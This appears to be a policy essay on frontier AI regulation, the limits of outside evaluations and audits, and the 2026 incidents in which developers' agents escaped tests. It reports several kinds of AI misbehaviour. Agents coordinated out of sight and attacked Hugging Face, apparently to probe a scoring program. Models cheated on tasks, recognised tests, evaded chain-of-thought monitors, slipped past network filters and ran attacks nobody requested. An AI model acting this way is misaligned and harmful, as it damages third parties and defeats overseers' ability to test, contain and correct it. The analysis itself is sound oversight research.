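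SB 53's publication duties have given outsiders a way to check on AI companies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The allegation is not a court finding, but before SB 53, a company that failed to publish such an assessment would have risked only criticism.

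California used older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company in September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the lawsuit, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

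The lawsuit gives some support to the view that existing law suffices. A broad, older law let the state challenge conduct that its new, specific law had missed, and surrendering profits could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. But the state acted only after the attack, and no court has yet decided whether the older law applies. Bonta's office also says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem, because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. Incident reporting requirements are meant partly to get officials this kind of information without a lawsuit.

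Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step". They want California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, to develop more capacity for evaluation, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Their report concentrates on how to carry out the law. Some contributors have ties to the companies or to the policy itself. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the state report that first proposed "trust but verify", has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the Carnegie project, has joined OpenAI.

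The public still can't judge how well confidential reporting works. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, and that summary will leave out the companies' names.

### Europe's first requests

In late August 2026, within a month of receiving its powers, the Commission sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, including security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training content. Much of the first enforcement was therefore about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

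According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission's stronger powers include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and it is building secure facilities to test models itself. Doing its own testing would make it less dependent on what companies choose to tell it than the FAA was with Boeing.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission could formally investigate both companies starting in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during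 internal research. If the Commission agrees, developers will have to treat their experiments as well as their products as subject to European law.

### Whether legislators know enough

Opponents of AI laws often argue that legislators understand too little to write technical rules, and that any rule they write will soon be out of date. Shavell's test of who knows more about a risk gives this argument some support. Newsom made a related point in his veto message, where he called for rules that keep pace with the technology.

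Legislators have mostly left the technical decisions to others. Developers write the frameworks, and experts wrote the EU's Code. A panel of 60 scientists advises the Commission. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" every year from 2027, though it can only recommend changes.

Legislators did write a specific rule defining a reportable incident, but it failed to cover the Hugging Face attack, its first big test. Technical ignorance had little to do with this failure. A duty to report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computers would have covered the attack, and nobody needs to understand neural networks to write it. The rule was also too lenient, whereas people who object that legislators lack technical knowledge usually fear that they will demand too much.

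Officials' lack of knowledge is a more serious problem once the reports arrive. If they can't tell a sound safety framework from a long but empty one, they will end up deferring to the companies. This is easier to fix than a bad law, because governments can hire people who know the difference. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, though a single appointment doesn't make an agency expert.

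### Whether the laws favour large companies

Writing frameworks, filing reports and paying auditors costs a company roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. This fixed cost is harder for a small company to afford and may help its largest competitors. OpenAI may have requested a stricter law because its views changed after the attack, but a company that could afford compliance more easily than its rivals would also have reason to request one.

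California, New York and Illinois limit the problem by exempting most small companies. A developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue. A developer that exceeds this threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. In California and New York, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

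Compliance costs are uncertain, especially since the Illinois audits won't start until 2028. If compliance, including an audit, cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Even 1% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company can compete at the frontier, where computing costs far more.

Complying with several laws costs more than complying with one, though the three states have limited the extra expense by sharing much of their wording. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the systemic-risk duties apply at a lower computing threshold and with no minimum revenue. Mistral could face much the same duties as Google for a model of the same size.

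Exempting small companies reduces safety. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model as capable as anyone's while its revenue is still below $500 million. It may also be unable to pay the damages it owes if its model causes harm. California's legislature partly foresaw this. It told the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies, which would allow the department to recommend counting the money a company has raised as well as its revenue.

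## What outside tests and audits can show about a frontier model

An official who receives a developer's risk report has to decide how much the tests behind it prove. Most are capability tests. An evaluator lists the ways a model could do harm, turns each into tasks, has the model attempt them, and uses the results to predict what it could do outside the laboratory. For example, if the model can't break into any of fifty practice computer networks, the evaluator may conclude that it would be little help to a hacker.

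This conclusion depends on whether the evaluator tested for the right dangers. In November 2025 METR examined whether further work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could soon lead to AI that automates AI research, or that copies itself and spreads beyond human control. METR did not assess the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The evaluation could therefore reassure readers somewhat, but only about the dangers METR studied.

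The evaluator must also bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools, more computing time or extra training. A criminal can spend months looking for the right combination, while some evaluators have had less than a week. The model must also behave in the test much as it would in use, which evaluators find increasingly hard to assume.

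### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A model fails a safety test when it does the dangerous thing being tested for. One clear failure proves that the model can do it under those conditions, even if the evaluator overlooked other dangers. A pass shows only that this evaluator didn't see the model do it with the tasks and time they used.

A pass can rule out very little. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the rate were one in 10,000, the chance of a clean result would be 97%. If customers then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would misbehave about a hundred times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the 300 runs were a fair sample of real use.

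A model's failure in a test can also mislead, because the evaluator may have built a situation too contrived to arise in practice. Such a failure shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Dangers that come before the final version

Tests of the final version come too late for dangers that arise during internal use. METR tried to address this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by using capability trends to estimate how far OpenAI's models could advance over the next six months. This allowed METR to draw cautious conclusions about unreleased successors, but it required the further assumption that progress would not suddenly break from the trend.

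Testing the internal models directly is better, if the companies allow it. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR didn't say this had happened. It could hardly have reached its conclusion by testing only the public models, because the danger depended partly on what the agents were allowed to do inside the companies and who was monitoring them.

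### Models that can recognise a test

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators who read it sometimes find speculation that the model is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists four models whose developers reported this: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. If a model with this evaluation awareness behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluator will underestimate the danger.

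Apollo and OpenAI tested whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the edits changed the behaviour, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. An evaluator who had seen only the 13.2% rate would have missed almost half of the misbehaviour. The size of the effect may be quite different in newer models.

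Evaluators can miss evaluation awareness if they read only the chain of thought. Anthropic found it in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, but the model put it into words in only 0.8%. Using another method, which translates internal activity into ordinary language, Anthropic found signs of it 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned a test. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects any result they get without deeper access. This is a sensible precaution, but these percentages don't show that awareness changes every result.

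The problem has grown since Apollo wrote. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well in the tests meant to detect bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. Mowshowitz expects future versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course.

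Evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model can hide an ability, which specialists call sandbagging, but it can't fake one it lacks. If it completes a difficult attack on a practice network, it has the skill, whether or not it recognised the test.

### When the tasks run out

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. It gives a model many tasks, mostly in programming, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Longer tasks are usually harder for models too, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A simple form of the curve is

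p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model can be trusted with 12-hour jobs. If β were 1, the same model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to three hours.

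The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, so that the horizon falls between them. By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was so high because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

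Harder tasks are expensive to make, partly because someone has to spend days doing each one to find out how long it takes. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the rest. The new collection also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold. METR thought the new tasks were better overall but probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

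The way evaluators analyze test results matters more as fewer tasks remain hard for new models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

METR's June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, getting credit without doing the task as intended. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if these runs counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and about 71 hours under a third scoring method. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

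No scoring rule resolves what cheating on a test shows about a model's ability, because the model may have been unable to do the task honestly or may have been able to but taken an easier route. Cheating is also evidence of how the model might behave in real use, which a measurement of ability leaves out.

#### METR's November update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. According to the report's full title, the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially,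 but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. Evaluators, too, can score a program automatically but need skilled people to judge a research plan, and those people may disagree.

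#### How far tidy tasks resemble real work

Critics had objected for some time that METR's original tasks were too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other AI agents, few require the model to use resources sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin goes further than METR and thinks the measurement provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten lives.

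Figures from inside a developer support a milder version of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' real tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents still failed more than half the time on the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas eight months earlier METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used its own models, tasks and estimates. OpenAI's figures also show the success rate doubling in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly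 tripling for the longer ones.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon doesn't show this variation. To judge a particular danger, evaluators need to know which tasks it resembles. Running a company's research programme takes a lot of judgement, so tidy tests probably overstate how close AI is to doing it. Breaking into a computer is more like the tidy tasks because the attacker usually knows at once whether it worked, so the tests may be a much better guide to that danger.

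### What an audit could add

A filter may block every dangerous request in a test but give no protection if hundreds of employees use a version of the model without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error: judging a whole from one part examined in isolation. It proposes audits in which outsiders with deep access to private information verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards.

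The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They would interview staff and might examine a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes of its decisions.

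How much of this an auditor needs depends on how much certainty readers want. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a reader could conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | A particular system has the properties the auditor describes, if the company's information is right | Yes; it matches the best practice of early 2026 |
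| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements | The company's overall risks are roughly as described | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | The findings hold even where the company's word would have been unreliable | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent verification to expose deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

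Auditors who take less on trust have to check more, so their audits take longer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 on one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An audit of the whole company would need many more people or much more time.

An auditor working at AAL-1 might well have missed the test pilot's finding that Boeing withheld from the FAA, while an auditor at AAL-4 should have found it. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an AAL-4 audit of an AI developer, so anyone reading an audit report on one today must consider that the company may have hidden something.

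Because developers change their systems often, *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

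An AAL-4 audit would rule out important deception by the company but not, by itself, a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator has to examine the model's internals to rule that out.

### White-box access

Apollo's post proposes a minimum level of access for evaluators who study loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and can't easily be brought back under it:

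- The full chain of thought lets them see whether a model mentions a test, and helps them to distinguish deliberate deception from an accident.
- Further training of the model, known as fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that ordinary instructions miss.
- Versions with fewer safeguards may reveal tendencies that safety training has suppressed without removing.
- Activations, the internal states a model passes through as it produces an answer, may show that it has recognised a test even when it writes nothing about it.

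Apollo also wants outsiders to have any tool the developer uses to make a model less aware of being tested. Anthropic used such a tool to suppress internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The general principle is that outside evaluators should get whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. The EU's Code of Practice says that a developer's in-house evaluators should have adequate access, which can include access to a model's activations. Apollo suggests that officials clarify what outsiders should get.

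Apollo's work would benefit from this access, so the company has an interest in the proposal. It also wrote the post with AVERI, the institute of Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two documents aren't independent. The technical argument is still strong, because the experiments that showed the effect of evaluation awareness required access that evaluators don't normally have. But activations may not be clear evidence, since researchers are still learning to interpret them, and suppressing a signal inside a model might also change its behaviour in ways unrelated to the test.

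#### Why developers refuse

Developers have two main reasons to refuse outside evaluators deeper access to a model. One is security, since each new person or computer with access to the weights gives thieves another opportunity to steal them, and criminals would most like to steal a version without safeguards. The other is protecting trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a company's training methods, or use a model's chains of thought to train an imitation.

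The trade-secret argument limited what METR could publish about Anthropic. METR reported in November that AI development at the company was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say where its findings depended on the missing material, but readers couldn't judge that material for themselves. This mattered more because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

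Anthropic's reason is only partly self-interested. If the missing details would help every developer build more powerful models sooner, publishing them could intensify the race that many safety researchers want to slow. But without those details, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is independent and competent, but it is much weaker than evidence that anyone can check.

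#### Ways to share secrets safely

*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows several methods from other industries. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise documents that no outsider may read, though the auditors would have to trust the summary. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report while the public got a shorter one.

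Apollo suggests that evaluators work in protected, isolated computing environments, and leaves the details to researchers. Such an environment could protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. An evaluator doesn't want to hand over its test questions, because the developer could train the next model to answer them. The developer would load its model into a sealed part of a computer, the evaluator would load its test, and neither could read the other's material. Only results both had agreed on beforehand, such as scores, would come out. The hardware could also record exactly which version of the model it had run, so a second evaluator could repeat the test on the same version.

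A sealed machine works best for a fixed test with a short answer. An evaluator looking for unexpected problems needs to follow hunches and examine raw material, and can't list every useful result in advance. People at the developer's offices can probably do that work better than a sealed machine can. Neither arrangement settles how much the public may see.

### Who is able to evaluate

Very few organisations can do this work, and the best known of them is small. METR has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR (2025) sought roughly $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, a tiny sum next to what developers spend on a frontier model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that, because of its limited capacity, it may measure a new model some time after release or not at all. If METR can't keep up with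 public models, it can't also audit every company, test unreleased models and build harder tasks without a lot more money and people.

An evaluator needs more than money and staff to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, and must be able to run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. The paper applies this standard to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Some of the projects designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access that the tests needed. None of these projects achieved more than partial independence.

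The division of labour was similar in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing and analysis. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself. By contrast, the EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, ran tests that others had designed. The study relies on public documents and a few cases, so it can't show what either body could have done alone. But it shows why a long list of participating countries can exaggerate how many could check a developer's claims without help.

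METR's position has a weakness by the same standard. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. Adan and colleagues count charitable grants as money under an evaluator's own control, but credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. With enough donations, METR could buy computing power instead of relying on credits, but it still could not buy access to an unreleased model, which depends on each company's policy, as Mother Jones notes.

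## The 2026 incidents and the argument that developers must not release what they cannot control

To test whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have contained them. Jensen Huang responded to these accidents with his fullest defence of the view that developers must take responsibility for their own systems, but the accidents are also some of the best evidence against that view.

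### The break-ins

The best-known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own. Over three days, agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

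OpenAI was in the best position to prevent this because it ran the test. It could have sealed the environment more tightly or noticed the tens of thousands of unauthorised messages. But OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An outside inspector might have found the weakness beforehand, much as METR later found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The state laws then in force didn't require OpenAI to let anyone inspect the environment.

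Anthropic's break-ins seem to have come from more ordinary mistakes. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Whoever set up the first tests could have prevented those three breaches by getting the settings right, and a check by a second person might have been enough.

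That September, Google also confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in the year. Irregular, an outside security firm, had helped run the tests in which this happened and was also involved in a similar case at Meta. Either the developer or the evaluator can prevent an escape from a shared test, but each may assume the other has checked the barriers. Their contract therefore needs to specify who is responsible for checking, especially if governments want more outside testing. Accidents can also reduce testing. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

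The UK AI Security Institute observed similar behaviour without harming anyone. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation before the model's release, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, against simulated targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute could contain Astra during the test, but it couldn't retrain the model or decide how to release it, and OpenAI had begun the release more than three weeks before the results became public.

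### Huang's argument

Huang rejected new AI laws at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September, where Amodei had spoken earlier on the same stage. Stanciuc reports that Amodei imagined a carmaker whose rival has had a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes, and urged the AI industry to look at its own record. Huang set out his own view at more length in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, released on 23 September. His argument has five steps:

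1. Safety is an engineering problem. Testers must isolate agents properly, and developers must specify which ways of reaching a goal are off limits.
2. The developer knows its own system best, so it should test the system and decide when it is ready.
3. A developer is free not to launch a product, so if it launches an unsafe one, that is its own choice.
4. Customers reject unsafe products, and civil and criminal law already punish companies for the harm they do.
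5. A developer should therefore hold back any product it can't control, and if it can't even contain its experiments, it should close.

Dina reports in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) that Huang based the first step of the argument on the Hugging Face attack, which he said had revealed problems of both containment and alignment. The second step is mostly implicit in his view that the labs are responsible for testing their models and deciding when they are safe to release. He stated the third directly: "These are companies with agency." He also told Klein that if the labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great.

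He accepts more oversight than his remark at Dreamforce suggests. In the interview he supported third-party safety auditors. He also said he would add any missing regulation for self-driving cars and have the federal road safety agency write it, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. He objects to general rules for AI models, and to companies that ask for new rules while seeking relief from existing antitrust or product liability law. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that the labs could cooperate on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that unnamed AI companies also wanted protection from liability.

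Huang would therefore have developers make their systems safe, let auditors check those systems, and rely on courts and the regulators of particular products to compel developers. No regulator would have authority over frontier developers as such.

### How far safety is like checking a chip

Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that balance, and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. The figure for the labs is his own estimate, but his criticism doesn't depend on the exact number. One company failed to notice a message board used by 1,200 of its agents, and it could have put more effort into checking.

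Chip companies have a strong commercial reason to check their work, because they can't easily repair a hardware flaw after selling millions of chips. In 1994 Intel took a $475 million charge to replace Pentium processors that made mistakes in division, so it bore much of the cost of its mistake itself. Much of the harm from OpenAI's failed test, however, fell on Hugging Face, and a company has too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Nvidia's 80% is what a company will spend to protect itself, so it isn't evidence that an AI company will spend as much to protect strangers.

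Chip engineers also have a specification of what the chip should do with each instruction, and they can check the design against it. Containment can be tested in a similar way, because the requirement that nothing get out of the test environment is fairly clear. Huang described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. This is harder because nobody can list every harmful method that an agent might discover. If OpenAI had prohibited attacks on Hugging Face, for example, the rule would not have covered other companies. A broader instruction, such as "stay within the test", covers more cases, but engineers then have to find out whether the model will follow it in situations they haven't tried.

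The problem is still an engineering one. Wallstreetcn reports that Huang sees AI as software with an objective but no will of its own, and therefore thinks isolation and other technical methods can make it safe. He also counts safety, alignment and evaluation as part of technical progress. A researcher who fears a catastrophe could agree with all of that and still think the engineering is years from completion. Engineers are the right people to work on an engineering problem, but they may not solve it before the next model is ready.

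Even good containment can fail. Suppose each test has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an agent out. A developer that runs 1,000 tests a year has a 63% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To bring this below 5%, it would have to reduce the chance per test to about one in 20,000. A developer could honestly say that it can contain its experiments, because nearly all of them stay contained, and still have an escape most years. Huang's rule that a lab must close if it can't contain its experiments sets no limit on how often containment may fail.

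### Confidence and knowledge

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on the agents' reasoning and messages, which came from OpenAI's test. A government agency would have needed the same records. Outsiders can add useful judgement, but they usually depend on the developer for evidence.

A developer can have evidence of a problem without having examined it. OpenAI had the records throughout the attack but did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. Anthropic's misconfigured tests began at least three months before it told the public about them. Each developer presumably believed its test was safe, since it ran it. Huang's advice to release only what one is confident about depends on that confidence being justified, because a sincere but mistaken company would follow the advice and still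 do harm.

Huang made a related criticism of people who are confident about danger when Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI destroys society. He called the estimate irresponsible and said it had no basis in science or research. He pointed out that Hinton had once advised against training more radiologists, a prediction that proved wrong. This is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's forecasts about jobs. Nobody can derive his 10% from past data, but the lack of data makes it equally hard to establish that the risk is negligible. Huang's own confidence about the long term also rests on judgement.

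Outside auditors are useful here because they have less reason to share the developer's assumptions. Huang seems to accept this, since he supports using them, but he doesn't say who would choose them or what would happen if a company ignored them. In Gujarat, audits were of little use until the plants stopped choosing their auditors and someone else repeated the auditors' readings.

### What OpenAI held back

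OpenAI's conduct after the attack is Huang's best evidence that developers can stop. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

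A larger pause followed in September. During a training run on the 20th, an agent got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

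On 28 September, five days after Klein's interview appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI held the model back without an order from a regulator and despite having large competitors that could take its customers, which is almost exactly the behaviour Huang recommends.

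The pauses followed accidents, though, and some of the harm had already happened. The shelved release is more impressive because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model. But OpenAI was soon selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was describing as the latest frontier model by early December. OpenAI may have fixed the fault that led it to shelve GPT-6.1, but the new model's greater evaluation awareness makes its test results harder to trust, and outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word that it was ready.

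#### Pressure from rivals

More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein raised the letter, Huang replied that he couldn't accept that some 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to launch untested products. His reply misses the point, because the letter describes pressure from other labs. A company may fear losing customers, staff and investors to a less careful competitor even if no member of the public wants it to hurry.

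Huang is right that pressure doesn't remove responsibility. A lorry driver who speeds because other firms deliver faster is still to blame for a crash. But a government deciding whether to enforce a speed limit needs to predict how drivers will behave, and if the fastest ones win all the contracts, telling each driver to take responsibility probably won't slow the traffic much. Huang's third step is a good answer to a company that makes excuses, but a weak reason to expect that companies will choose safety when they would lose their position by doing so.

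One company's restraint also leaves its competitors free to continue. OpenAI could stop its own models from attacking anyone by switching them off, but that would not stop Anthropic's or Google's. If the danger comes from whichever lab is least careful, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause, caution at the other labs does little to protect the public. This matters less for risks confined to one company's products. A lab that holds back an unreliable customer-service agent protects its customers from that agent whatever its rivals do.

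### What existing law can punish

When Klein asked about the attack, Huang first drew a comparison to robotaxis, which he said nobody should sell without making sure that they can drive safely. Klein pointed out that the agents weren't yet available to the public, according to the French technology site Clubic. Huang then extended his argument to experiments, saying that if one reveals a flaw, the lab must find the cause and change how it tests.

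Some of his reasoning doesn't extend so easily. OpenAI's freedom not to launch the agents couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't launched them. Customers couldn't have avoided the agents either, because Hugging Face had never bought the system that harmed it, and OpenAI's customers had no way to know how carefully the company ran its tests. Customers could still put pressure on OpenAI by leaving because of the attack, but they would be punishing the company for something that had little to do with the quality of what they were buying.

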